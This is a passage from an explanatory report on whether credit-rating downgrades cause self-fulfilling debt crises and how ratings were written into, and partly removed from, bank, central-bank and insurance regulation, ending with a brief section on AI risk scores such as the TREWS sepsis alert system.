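| Greece | 0.14 | 12 |
| Portugal | 0.5 | 8 |
| Ireland | 1.5 | 7 |
| Spain | 0.5 | 3 |

The press release concludes that the agencies bear "a central responsibility for the debt crisis", but the estimates cannot show that. The abstract of the 2017 version says only that the effect of ratings on interest rates was strong enough to permit more than one equilibrium. This does not establish that a downgrade pushed any particular country over the threshold.

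The figure for Greece is also hard to believe. It implies that Greece's economic statistics justified almost no downgrade while the country admitted that its budget figures were false, fell into a deep recession and needed two rescues. A formula fitted to statistics can miss reasons for doubt that any lender would consider important, such as whether the next set of accounts will be honest. A similar formula would not easily capture the risk in Ireland either, where the government had taken on its banks' losses before anyone knew how large they would be. Greece's later default does not show whether the downgrades were correct or self-fulfilling, because it would have followed in either case.

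Another problem is that many governments have had ratings below A for years without defaulting. The developing countries in El-Shagi and von Schweinitz's data had an average rating of about BBB-. Gärtner and Griesbach could reply that the threshold was unusually high in Europe during the crisis. Ireland, Portugal and Spain later regained ratings of A or better, but with help from rescue loans and the European Central Bank (ECB), so this does not show that they could have recovered on their own.

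### A longer record with one equilibrium

El-Shagi and von Schweinitz also estimated two curves, but used monthly data on 46 countries from January 1980 to January 2014. Their first equation predicts each month's change in a government's yield from its current rating, its current yield and recent changes in both. Their second uses similar information to predict upgrades and downgrades. The equations allow upgrades and downgrades to have different effects, and the effect of a notch to vary along the rating scale.

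Their curves cross only once, at a rating of AA- and a yield of about 2.5% after inflation. At lower ratings, governments typically paid too little interest for the yield to justify further downgrades. In the example above, the rating in the right-hand column would always be better than the one in the left for governments below AA-. To test how much this result depended on chance, El-Shagi and von Schweinitz repeated the estimates on 1,000 simulated data sets. In 98% of them, yields pushed ratings upwards from every grade below A-, where Gärtner and Griesbach had found extreme danger.

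They also looked at yields in the year before and after a rating change. Yields tended to peak around the time of a downgrade and then fall, whereas in a spiral they would keep rising. Agencies may tend to act when yields are unusually high, in which case a fall would be likely anyway. Even so, this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that downgrades regularly set off spirals.

Downgrades were still expensive for governments with low ratings. A two-notch cut had no reliably detectable effect on yields for governments rated above BB-. A cut from B+ to B- raised yields by about 3 percentage points after a year, and the effect was detectable for more than six years. A cut from B- to CCC raised them by more than 12 points after two years, and they stayed at least 5 points higher for almost five years. If a government with debt of 60% of GDP refinanced a sixth of it at a yield 12 points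 higher, its annual interest bill would rise by 1.2% of GDP. Governments with low ratings also tend to have short-term debt, so they would have to refinance at the higher yields sooner.

These estimates may overstate the harm from ratings. The model contains only ratings and yields, so the estimated effect of a downgrade may include the effect of the bad news that prompted it. This makes the lack of a detectable effect at higher ratings more convincing, and the estimated harm at low ratings less so. The evidence for the lowest ratings also relies heavily on Greece, the only country in the data whose yields exceeded 20% after inflation.

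The paper found that two downgrades in consecutive months raised the chance of a third from 1% to 44%, ignoring other influences. Part of this increase is probably due to the slowest agency catching up with the others, rather than to a spiral, because the agencies often act one after another. Even after two such downgrades, a government that began at B had only a 2% chance of falling into default in the paper's simulations, and for governments with better ratings the chance was almost zero.

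However, governments return to the single equilibrium so slowly that people living in the country would find it hard to tell whether it was recovering or stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the simulations, a government in default took a median of 26 years to regain investment grade and 81 years to reach AA-.

### Could ratings explain what happened to Greece?

El-Shagi and von Schweinitz tested their model by simulating what would normally happen to a country in Greece's situation in June 2010. Greece's actual ratings and yields stayed close to the simulation until about the end of 2010, then became far worse than the downgrades could explain. The researchers blame this on the recession and political opposition to reform, which made investors doubt that Greece could or would repay.

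This is good evidence that a typical feedback between ratings and yields was too weak to ruin Greece, but the feedback in Greece may not have been typical. Most of the countries in the data had their own currencies and central banks that could create money to buy government bonds. Greece could not create euros, so investors may have been more likely to panic about it than about an equally indebted country with its own currency. The simulation also begins after Greece's rating had fallen to the edge of junk, so it does not test the effect of the earlier downgrades.

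A panic, like a run on a bank, could also have been self-fulfilling without much help from the agencies. In the summer of 2012, the ECB promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. De Vries and De Haan (2014) found that yields in the euro area's weaker countries then fell quickly, while those countries' ratings stayed very low. If low ratings had been the main reason for high yields, yields should not have fallen so far before the ratings improved. The agencies may still have contributed to the panic when it began, and the ECB's rules about which bonds banks could use as collateral gave investors another reason to watch ratings.

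Over shorter periods, ratings and yields seem to influence each other. Afonso, Furceri and Gomes (2012) found that European yields reacted strongly to rating changes, especially to bad news, and that investors mostly did not anticipate these changes one to two months ahead. They also found some evidence of two-way Granger causality, which means that past ratings helped predict yields and vice versa. Because this test only measures prediction, a budget scandal that moved yields on Monday and ratings on Thursday could make yields appear to cause the downgrade. Even if both effects are real, they create a spiral only if they are strong enough to sustain each other. Url also found no vicious circle between ratings and yields.

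Downgrades could also affect neighbouring countries. Arezki, Candelon and Sy (2011) found that when Fitch cut Greece from A- to BBB+ in December 2009, the cost of insuring several other euro-area governments' debt against default rose. Such effects varied a lot in size, and investors could also have been reacting to what Greece's problems implied about its neighbours.

### Why the studies disagree

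Much of the disagreement comes from the periods the two studies cover. Gärtner and Griesbach studied three years in which ratings and yields were deteriorating together in several countries. Over so few years, a common cause can easily look like a spiral, and there is little time for recoveries. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz had 34 years of data, including many recoveries, but nearly 60% of their observations were of governments rated AA- or better. An average over mostly calm decades could hide feedback that becomes dangerous only in a crisis.

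The results also depend on the frequency of the data. Daily data can capture investors' reaction to an announcement before much other news arrives, but a jump in yields that disappears within a month costs a government almost nothing. Monthly data are better for measuring lasting costs, but more can happen between observations. Afonso, Furceri and Gomes's finding that yields react strongly to downgrades is therefore compatible with El-Shagi and von Schweinitz's finding that most downgrades have no lasting effect.

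The studies also use different controls. Gärtner and Griesbach's equation for ratings includes economic conditions as well as interest rates. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz left out economic conditions because their model already took a lot of computation, and argued that yields react to economic news quickly enough to stand in for it.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is about what makes a downgrade unjustified. Gärtner and Griesbach treat a downgrade as arbitrary if economic statistics do not explain it. But the result depends on which statistics are used, and debt and deficits alone are a poor guide to a government's rating. In *Ratings, Debt, and Deficits*, Blanchard, Leigh and Mishra (2026) compared actual ratings with a simple model of whether governments can sustain their debts. Governments with the same debt and the same forecast budget balance before interest had very different ratings.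 The agencies may be biased, or they may be considering things the model omits, such as a government's record of paying its debts. But lasting differences between countries can't explain why one country loses 12 notches in two years. Either the agencies changed their standards, as Gärtner and Griesbach believe, or they learned something that was not in the statistics.

On balance, the evidence does not support the claim that downgrades caused either crisis. The East Asian crisis began before most of the downgrades, and the Greek crisis began with a disclosure about the budget. Downgrades more likely made the crises somewhat worse, particularly in Greece after its rating fell to junk. None of these studies can measure how much worse, because nobody knows what yields would have been if the agencies had waited.

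### The United States in 2025

Moody's cut the United States from Aaa to Aa1 after markets closed on Friday 16 May 2025, removing the country's last top rating from the three main agencies. The yield on ten-year US government bonds then rose by 0.046 percentage points, from about 4.44% to 4.485%, according to Fortune (2025). FI Desk's *Moody's strips US of its final triple-A* reports a brief rise of 0.09 percentage points, to 4.53%. The 30-year yield rose above 5% on Monday but fell back to about 4.92% by midday, according to ABC News (2025).

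The United States has debt of about 100% of GDP, so a lasting rise of 0.09 percentage points in yields would cost it about 0.09% of GDP a year once it had refinanced all of that debt. When S&P made the first such downgrade in 2011, yields fell because worried investors bought US government bonds for safety (Fortune, 2025). Neither reaction was close to a spiral, though they may understate the effect of the ratings, since few people on Wall Street were surprised by the 2025 downgrade and yields could have risen in advance.

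By early October 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield had reached 5.27%, although none of the three agencies had cut the US rating again. The US budget is more exposed to yields at that level than it used to be, because the Treasury has been replacing long-term debt with short-term debt that it must refinance sooner.

### France and Belgium in 2025 and 2026

Fitch and S&P both cut France to A+ in the autumn of 2025. A year later, its borrowing costs were much higher. The ten-year yield reached 5.14% on 22 October 2026, its highest since June 2002, according to Reuters' *French bond selloff eases as country spared ratings downgrade* (2026). This appears to fit the spiral that critics describe.

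But yields had risen in other countries too. Belgium paid 4.41% on new ten-year debt that month, its highest rate since 2011. The Brussels Times' *Belgian 10-year borrowing hits highest rate since 2011* (2026) attributes the rise to the war in Iran, which raised energy prices and led investors to expect higher interest rates, and to competition from American technology companies borrowing to build data centres. A better measure of France's own problems is the gap between its yield and Germany's, since Germany has a top rating and uses the same currency. The Brussels Times' *Belgian and French bond yields rise further* (2026) puts France's gap at 1.69 percentage points on 22 October and Belgium's at 1.08.

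Ratings do not explain why France paid more than Belgium. Moody's had cut Belgium's rating in April 2026, and at A1 it was a notch below France's Aa3 (The Brussels Times, *Moody retains Belgium's credit rating*, 2026), but investors charged Belgium 0.6 points less. Lenders had reasons to worry about France that were unrelated to a downgrade, including a divided parliament, an approaching presidential election and weeks of protests that had turned into riots.

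Investors then expected Moody's to downgrade France on 23 October, according to Xinhua's *Moody's keeps France's Aa3 sovereign credit rating unchanged with negative outlook* (2026), but Moody's left the rating unchanged. The market's reaction gives a rough estimate of how much one notch affected yields. On the following Monday, France's ten-year yield fell from about 5.02% to 4.98%, and the gap with Germany's narrowed by 0.05 percentage points. If investors had thought a downgrade 80% likely, the full effect of a notch would be about 0.06 points. Once France had refinanced all its debt, that would cost it about 0.07% of GDP a year. Less street unrest and lower oil prices probably explain part of the fall, so the notch's effect may have been even smaller.

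Higher yields did affect how the agencies judged France. On 30 October, Fitch changed its outlook, which signals where a rating may go next, from stable to negative. Higher borrowing costs were among its reasons, according to Morningstar's *Fitch Lowers France's Outlook to Negative From Stable* (2026). S&P did the same four weeks later and mentioned rising interest spending, according to Xinhua's *S&P affirms France's sovereign credit rating, revises outlook to negative* (2026). Moody's had kept its rating partly because it expected France's borrowing costs to ease. If they don't, it will have a reason to downgrade. However, the ratings seem to have had too little effect on yields to complete a spiral.

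Senegal is closer to the position in which El-Shagi and von Schweinitz found large costs. Moody's cut its rating to Caa2, well below B, in a decision reported at the start of September 2026. Its debt was near 108% of GDP, and interest took 23.7% of state revenue, according to *Moody's Cuts Senegal to Caa2 as Debt Nears 108% of GDP* (Ncube, 2026). A government with debts that large would struggle to pay a higher yield, whether investors demanded it because of the downgrade or because of the debts that led to the downgrade.

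## How were ratings written into financial rules, and what happened when regulators removed them?

Regulatory reliance is the use of private ratings in laws and official rules to decide what an institution may own or how much capital it needs. It began in the United States during the Great Depression.

In 1931, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, allowed banks to value bonds rated Baa or better at the price they had paid. Banks had to count part of any fall in the price of lower-rated bonds as a loss. On 15 February 1936, the OCC banned banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly or predominantly speculative". In a footnote, it explained that these terms "may be found in recognized rating manuals", and that a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals.

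When bankers asked which grades were now off limits, the Comptroller, J. F. T. O'Connor, refused to name any. In his reply, which Morrill (1936) circulated in *Interpretation of Comptroller's Regulation re Investment Securities*, he wrote that naming a grade might lead bankers to think they could meet their responsibilities just by looking up the rating. He wanted them to use the rating manuals as an aid, not as their only guide, and he allowed them to buy sound unrated bonds.

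O'Connor would not set a cutoff rating, but Moody's told its subscribers that the rule excluded bonds rated Ba or lower. A New York firm soon published a list of every eligible bond. About half the bonds traded on the New York Stock Exchange were not on it, according to Bernstein's *The Costs of Curbing Speculation* (2019).

The rule changed what a rating allowed banks to do without changing any ratings, which makes it a good natural experiment. Bernstein finds that yields on speculative bonds rose by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points relative to investment-grade bonds, even when the same company had issued both. Shares in companies that relied on speculative bonds fell by 3% to 5%. Shareholders and lenders both lost in 1936, whereas when Moody's introduced finer grades in 1982, shareholders gained roughly what lenders lost. This suggests that the 1936 rule reduced the value of the companies,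 rather than just shifting value from lenders to shareholders. Banks could keep the bonds they already owned, so the damage came from losing future buyers, not from forced sales.

Any ban on risky bonds would have hurt these companies, even one that didn't mention ratings. Basing the ban on ratings also gave them a reason to aim for a particular grade. Bernstein describes a company near the investment-grade cutoff that sold fewer bonds than it had planned in order to qualify. Borrowing less may have made the company safer, but it probably also meant investing less.

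### From the SEC to Basel

Brokers must hold capital in case the securities they own lose value. In 1975, the SEC began to let them hold less against bonds with good ratings. To settle whose ratings would count, it recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Congress and other regulators then used the same label in their own rules. At a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing on Enron, published as *Rating the Raters* (2002), Senator Joseph Lieberman spoke of "hundreds of laws and regulations" that required ratings. Some had little to do with investors. Schools needed ratings to join certain financial aid programmes, and highway projects needed them to qualify for federal money.

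Ratings became part of international banking rules in 2004 through Basel II, an agreement among bank supervisors from the main financial centres. Basel II required banks to hold capital, which is funding from shareholders that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. Under its standard method, the weight for a loan to a company depended on the company's rating. An A rating meant a weight of 50%, so a bank needed 4 of capital for a loan of 100 (100 × 50% × 8%).

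The table gives the capital needed for each 100 of lending. The last column covers securitised debt, which is backed by a pool of other loans.

| Rating | Company loan, Basel II | Company loan, current Basel standard | Securitised debt, Basel II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA to AA- | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A+ to A- | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| BB+ to BB- | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Below BB- | 12 | 12 | 100 |
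| Unrated | 8 | 8 | 100 |

Capital is expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Suppose a bank pays 4% on the money it borrows and its shareholders require 12%. If a company's rating drops from A- to BBB+, Basel II requires the bank to hold another 4 of capital for every 100 it lends the company. That capital costs 8 percentage points more than borrowed money, so the bank must charge the company about 0.32 percentage points more to break even, even if it thinks the downgrade was a mistake. Researchers have measured effects of similar size on yields in natural experiments.

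A cliff effect is a large, sudden consequence of a small change in a score. Under Basel II, the capital requirement for a company loan doubled when the company's rating fell from A- to BBB+, but did not change at the investment-grade line. The current standard, which supervisors agreed in 2017, adds an intermediate step, so the requirement rises from 4% of the loan to 6% and then 8% as the rating falls. The cliffs for securitised debt were far larger. When a mortgage security fell from BBB- to BB+, the bank needed three and a half times as much capital, and if it fell to B+, the bank had to hold capital equal to the security's whole value. The agencies downgraded thousands of these securities from 2007 onwards, when banks were already losing money and could not easily raise more capital.

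The risk weight for unrated companies discourages the weakest borrowers from getting a rating. A company that expects a rating below BB- is better off with none, because its bank then needs 8 of capital for every 100 lent, instead of 12.

### The European Central Bank's minimum rating

Central banks rely on ratings too. The ECB lends to banks against collateral, and normally accepts a bond only if its rating meets a minimum. The minimum was A- until October 2008, when the ECB lowered it to BBB- for most assets to help banks through the financial crisis. For government bonds, the ECB uses the best rating from any agency it recognises, so only one of those agencies has to rate the bond at or above the minimum.

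Suppose a Greek bank owns government bonds worth €100 million, and the ECB will lend it 90% of their value. If the last agency to rate Greece investment grade cuts the country's rating to BB+, the bank can no longer borrow against the bonds and has to find €90 million elsewhere. Other banks would know this in advance and might avoid the bank and the bonds.

The ECB repeatedly suspended its minimum rating to prevent this from happening, and at times withdrew the exception.

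| Date | ECB decision on Greek government bonds |
| --- | --- |
| May 2010 | Suspended the minimum rating |
| February 2012 | Stopped accepting the bonds after agencies declared a partial default |
| March 2012 | Accepted them again, with a guarantee backed by other euro-area governments |
| July 2012 | Stopped accepting them when the guarantee expired |
| December 2012 | Suspended the minimum rating again |
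| February 2015 | Restored the minimum rating, which excluded the bonds |
| June 2016 | Suspended it again |
| August 2018 | Restored it when Greece's rescue programme ended |
| April 2020 | Accepted the bonds again because of the pandemic |

The first suspension came six days after S&P cut Greece to junk, while Moody's and Fitch still rated it investment grade. The suspension meant that further downgrades would not stop Greek banks from borrowing from the ECB.

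But the suspension also made the banks' funding depend on the ECB's judgement of the rescue negotiations rather than on ratings. In February 2015, without any new downgrade to prompt it, the ECB withdrew the exception because it could no longer assume that a new Greek government would agree terms with its lenders. Greek banks had to borrow from their national central bank instead, at a higher interest rate. Greece stopped needing exceptions in 2023, when it regained investment grade.

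### Do the rules force investors to sell?

American insurers are a good test case for forced sales because they own about a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds and must report their trades. State regulators limit insurers' holdings of junk bonds and require more capital for them. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) describes rules under which a life insurer needed capital of 1.3% of a bond's value if the bond was rated BBB-, and 4.6% if it was rated BB+.

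*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009) examined 1,179 bonds that rating agencies cut from investment grade to junk between 2001 and 2005. If a downgrade only gives investors bad news, a bond's price should fall and stay down, whereas if insurers have to sell in a hurry, the price should fall too far and then recover as other buyers gradually step in. The study accounted for movements in interest rates, share prices and the wider bond market, and for trading costs.

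| | Cut to junk | Cut to BBB- |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical price effect around the downgrade | About -10% | About -3.5% |
| Typical price effect 20 weeks later | About -2% | Between -3.5% and -4% |

Only the bonds cut to junk recovered. A typical investor who bought them in the five weeks after the downgrade and sold about 15 weeks later made 6% more than market conditions would explain. Insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell, and the bonds they held typically fell by more than 14% in the first five weeks, compared with less than 8% for bonds held by insurers with plenty of capital.

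These comparisons are good evidence that the rules cause some forced sales, but the amounts were modest. In the week of the downgrade, insurers sold about $1.3 million more of each bond than they bought, nearly three times as much as for bonds cut to BBB-. Two weeks before the downgrade, prices had already fallen by about 10%, so many investors sold in anticipation. Weakly capitalised insurers may also have owned riskier bonds, which would have fallen further anyway. In the published version of the paper, Ellul and colleagues add that the price effects seem larger when the insurance industry is in trouble and other buyers are short of capital.

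A temporary drop in a bond's price hurts the company that issued it only if the company has to borrow before the price recovers. If a ten-year bond that pays 6% a year falls from 100 to 90, its yield rises to about 7.5%. A company that had to sell new bonds while the price was down would pay about 1.5 points more, several times the effect found for strong companies at the sovereign ceiling. A company that could wait four months would avoid most of the extra interest.

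### Do agencies sell information or permission?

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that rating agencies mainly sell "regulatory licences". In his view, a borrower pays for a good rating because the rating lets banks, insurers and funds buy its bonds under the rules, whether or not it tells them anything new. Unlike an ordinary seller of information, an agency can therefore keep its customers even if its information is bad, as long as the rules refer to its ratings. Partnoy thought this explained why the agencies had become so profitable since the 1970s even though their ratings often lagged behind bond prices.

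Senator Fred Thompson made a similar point at the 2002 hearing, when he said the agencies could effectively tax companies that issued debt. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, had also worried about this. Bernstein quotes him telling the SEC that by using ratings in regulation, governments "fundamentally change the nature of the product agencies sell".

However, investors paid for ratings long before any rule required them. By 1928, at least one agency rated over 98% of American corporate debt. Yields also responded to John Moody's first ratings and to Lehman's relabelling, neither of which involved official rules. Agencies must therefore sell something besides the regulatory licence that Partnoy describes.

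But the licence clearly has some value, as the effects of the 1936 rule and of the SEC's certification of DBRS show.

Revenue at the ratings division of Moody's grew from about $1.5 billion in 2010, when American regulators began to remove ratings from their rules, to about $3.8 billion in 2024. It should have fallen if agencies sold only licences. The growth is weak evidence against Partnoy, though, because the bond market also grew and insurers' rules still used ratings. Private contracts and fund managers' mandates also refer to ratings, so companies would need them even if every official rule disappeared.

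### Taking ratings out of the rules

Rating agencies had given AAA ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, so after the 2008 crisis governments wanted to rely less on ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, directed every federal agency to find its rules that required the use of ratings, remove those references, and substitute another standard of creditworthiness.

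In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published non-binding principles with a similar aim. It wanted authorities to remove ratings from laws wherever they had a suitable alternative, and it wanted banks and investors to assess credit risk themselves. It worried mainly about "mechanistic" reliance, where a downgrade automatically leads many institutions to sell at once. The principles also covered central banks' collateral rules and private contracts, like AIG's, that require more collateral after a downgrade.

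A 2013 European Union regulation required financial institutions not to rely solely or mechanistically on ratings. It set a goal of deleting all references to ratings used for regulatory purposes from EU law by 2020, provided that regulators had found good alternatives. It also required agencies to announce in advance the dates on which they would publish ratings of governments, and to publish them while markets were closed.

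The OCC had many references to ratings to remove. Its *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2010) lists, for example, a limit on certain securities backed by loans to small businesses. A bank could hold unlimited amounts from one issuer if the securities had one of the top two grades, but only 25% of its capital and surplus if they had the third or fourth. A bank with $100 million of capital and surplus could therefore own $60 million of one issuer's securities if they were rated AA-, but only $25 million if they were rated A+.

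In June 2012, the OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012) removed ratings from the definition of "investment grade". A bank must now decide for itself whether the borrower is unlikely to default and will probably repay in full and on time. Under the OCC's guidance (2012), banks may still consider ratings but must not rely on them exclusively. O'Connor told bankers something similar in 1936, but they followed the ratings anyway, and a small bank that cannot afford its own credit analysts may still do so.

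Federal regulators had more trouble replacing ratings in capital rules. The American rules of 2013 gave almost all company loans a weight of 100%, so a bank needed 8 of capital for a loan of 100 whatever the company's rating. This removed the cliffs, but it also meant that loans to safe and risky companies needed the same capital, which gives a bank a reason to lend to the riskier ones because they pay more interest. The current Basel standard offers a compromise for countries that do not use ratings. A loan of 100 needs 5.2 of capital if the bank judges that the company is investment grade and the company has securities listed on an exchange. Other loans to large companies need 8, so there is still a cliff, but it depends on the bank's judgment instead of a rating.

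### Why ratings remain

In 2026, ratings still determine capital requirements under the standard Basel method and the EU's banking rules, as well as for American insurers. The ECB also still uses them to decide which collateral to accept. In 2016, the European Commission reported that it had found nothing that could fully replace them. The EU's 2020 deadline for removing ratings from its rules passed, and the revised banking rules that took effect in 2025 still include them.

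The alternatives also have faults. Banks that estimate risk with their own models can hold less capital by setting their estimates too low. Simple ratios such as debt to earnings leave out much of what a lender needs to know, and companies can manipulate them. Partnoy suggested using bond yields, which respond to news faster than ratings do and reflect the views of many investors. But yields could make self-fulfilling predictions worse. If a rule barred insurers from owning bonds that yielded more than 3 points above government debt, a few nervous sellers could push a bond at 2.9 points over the limit. Insurers would then have to sell, which would raise the yield further and might push similar bonds over the limit. A rating agency that waits to see whether bad news will last can prevent some of these false alarms.

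Insurers in the United States are regulated by the states, so section 939A does not apply to them. The states coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), written for the NAIC, explains that ratings save NAIC staff from modelling every investment. It describes a shift from "blind reliance" towards "informed reliance", in which regulators check the ratings they use.

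### Mortgage securities after 2009

The NAIC did replace ratings for one large class of investments. In 2009, the agencies were downgrading many mortgage securities, and S&P cut about half of all the structured securities it rated that year. Under the existing rules, insurers would have needed four times as much capital for their mortgage securities as in 2008. SFS's *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, a summary of research by Kathleen Weiss Hanley and Stanislava Nikolova, describes a general problem in which capital requirements depend on ratings, so downgrades across a connected financial system create a need for relief from those requirements.

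The NAIC said it no longer trusted the ratings of these securities and hired two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, to estimate how much each security would lose. The capital an insurer needed then depended on the expected loss minus any loss the insurer had already recorded in its accounts. Becker and colleagues give the example of a security with an expected loss of 12% that an insurer values at 90% of face value. The insurer has already recorded 10 points of the loss, so it needs capital for about 2 points.

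Capital is meant to cover losses that are worse than expected, but this formula left little or no capital for them. Suppose an insurer values a security at 80% of its face value and the expected loss is 20%. The insurer needs almost no capital, so if the security then loses 35%, almost nothing is set aside for the extra 15 points. Insurers had already marked down most of their mortgage securities by about as much as the expected loss, so the requirements nearly vanished. Becker and colleagues estimate that by 2010 the change had reduced the industry's capital requirements by more than $18 billion. Large life insurers benefited most.

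Insurers then kept many risky mortgage securities that they would otherwise have sold. The junk-rated share of their mortgage securities rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share of their other bonds rated junk stayed at about 5%. Insurers kept selling other bonds after downgrades, so a general change in their willingness to take risks does not explain the difference. Life insurers also bought more of the new junk-rated commercial mortgage securities, though in small amounts. The NAIC had extended the relief to securities that did not yet exist, which a wish to prevent panic selling in 2009 cannot explain.

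The new system still had thresholds, and these gave researchers a better test of forced sales than downgrades do. A life insurer needed capital of 1.3% for a security whose expected loss exceeded its recorded loss by 2.9 points, but 4.6% if the difference was 3 points. Two such securities are almost equally risky, so the rule is the insurer's only reason to treat them differently. Becker and colleagues find that life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell securities just above such thresholds. Property and casualty insurers did not respond to four of their five thresholds. The rules make some insurers sell, but they affect a small share of sales decisions.

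Replacing the ratings therefore prevented widespread forced sales, but mainly because the NAIC required much less capital. It could have kept the ratings and lowered the requirements, or used the new estimates and added a margin for unexpected losses. The experience provides little evidence about whether PIMCO and BlackRock predicted losses better than the agencies had.

### Private ratings since 2021

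For other bonds, the NAIC kept using ratings but increased the number of categories from six to 20 at the end of 2021. With only six, an insurer needed as much capital for an A- bond as for an AAA one, and could earn more by choosing the riskiest bonds in each category.

| Rating | Capital per $100 of bonds, old scale | Capital per $100 of bonds, new scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | $0.39 | $0.16 |
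| A- | $0.39 | $1.02 |
| BBB- | $1.26 | $2.17 |
| BB+ | $4.46 | $3.15 |

The new scale reduced the cliff at the investment-grade line from $3.20 to about $1. But it also made almost every notch valuable, and insurers had a new way to gain notches, the private letter rating. The agency shows this rating only to the investor or borrower who pays for it and to a few others, including the regulator. It counts the same as a public rating for capital requirements. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that life insurers' investments with private ratings grew about tenfold after the NAIC proposed the new scale in 2017, and reached $478 billion in 2025. Much of the work has gone to smaller agencies. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor, the three main agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number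 rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000.

*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the insurers whose capital requirements rose most under the new scale moved furthest into privately rated bonds, especially if they had little capital to spare. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect borrowers' confidential information, but that alone would not explain this shift. The paper also compares bonds from the same company in the same quarter, and finds that capital requirements were about 1.9 percentage points lower for those with private ratings. The reform made the most affected insurers' portfolios look safer, but about half of the improvement disappears once the researchers correct for inflated private ratings.

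Researchers disagree about how much private ratings overstate credit quality. Gschossmann and colleagues find that privately rated bonds yield about 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, roughly the gap between BBB and BB. Drexler and Polacek find a larger gap of 1.26 points, but attribute a substantial part of it to the bonds being hard to sell, which ratings are not supposed to measure. Using defaults between 2020 and 2025, they estimate that private ratings were too high by about one notch overall, and by about three among investment-grade bonds. Those years did not include a long recession, so the defaults may not show how the bonds would perform in one.

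Private ratings are less accurate than public ones, according to a study by Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi described in Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The study found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to suffer a serious loss of value as public bonds with the same rating, but that agencies downgraded them less often. If insurers held as much capital for these bonds as for comparable public ones, they would need about $4.5 billion more, according to Institutional Investor. The rating agency KBRA, which sells private ratings, replied in *Private Credit* (2026) that this is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. The total looks small so far, but a few insurers could have far more of these bonds and much less capital than the average.

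Fewer downgrades also mean fewer forced sales. But if a rating stays high while the borrower weakens, the insurer will not set aside capital in time, and the eventual correction will be larger. Privately rated bonds are also harder to sell, so a forced sale could push their prices down further than in the cases that Ellul and colleagues studied.

In 2024 the NAIC adopted a power to challenge individual ratings, and its *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the power is now in operation. If NAIC staff think a rating is unreasonable, they ask the insurers that own the bond for information and make their own assessment. They can ask a group of state regulators to reject the rating only if their assessment differs from it by at least three notches. Most of the inflation that Drexler and Polacek measured is too small to meet that threshold. If the staff think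 a bond deserves BB+ and a private agency rates it BBB, the gap is only two notches, so the rating stands. The insurer then needs about $1.52 of capital for each $100 of the bond, instead of the $3.15 that a BB+ rating would require.

The NAIC also wants to vet the agencies themselves, partly by comparing each agency's ratings with other agencies' ratings and with yields. Hilton (2026) reports in *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* that insurers, agencies and others sent the NAIC about 90 pages of objections. Fitch wants the NAIC to judge agencies by how often the borrowers they rated later defaulted, though newer kinds of private debt have little history to check. S&P warned that agencies might copy one another to avoid standing out. If they did, they would make the same mistakes, and many institutions would have to respond to the same wrong downgrade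 at once. In August, the NAIC sent the plan back for revision.

Pressure for federal involvement has grown since then. Two insurers controlled by Mark Walter, chief executive of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners, are under federal investigation after disclosing that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as involving affiliated companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether state regulation was keeping up with insurers' growing investments in private credit. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC replied in September that its new powers were evidence that the system was adapting to the market, not that the federal government needed to fill a gap.

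## What happens to people when an AI risk score decides how they are treated?

Most actions that follow a downgrade hurt the borrower, but institutions that score people respond to high risk in more varied ways. If a patient seems likely to die, a hospital might give antibiotics sooner, which makes death less likely, or end life support, which makes it almost certain.

| Score | Threshold | Action | Who decides |
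| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREWS sepsis alert | High estimated risk, plus a sign of organ trouble | Check for sepsis and treat it | A clinician |
| Forecast of recovery from coma | No agreed number | End life support | Doctors and the family |
| COMPAS score for reoffending | "High risk" category | Prison instead of probation | A judge |
| Wisconsin dropout score | Less than a 78.5% chance of graduating, after a margin for error | Counselling, tutoring or nothing | School staff |

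In all four cases, a person can ignore the score, so none of these scores is a trigger like the ones in Enron's contracts. TREWS and the Wisconsin system use machine learning. COMPAS is an older commercial tool, and doctors mostly forecast recovery by combining tests and judgement.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours, so early antibiotics matter. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis. A clinician then records whether the patient appears to have it.

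Staff usually respond to these alerts, but they often disagree with them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals over two years and issued 31,591 alerts. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases.

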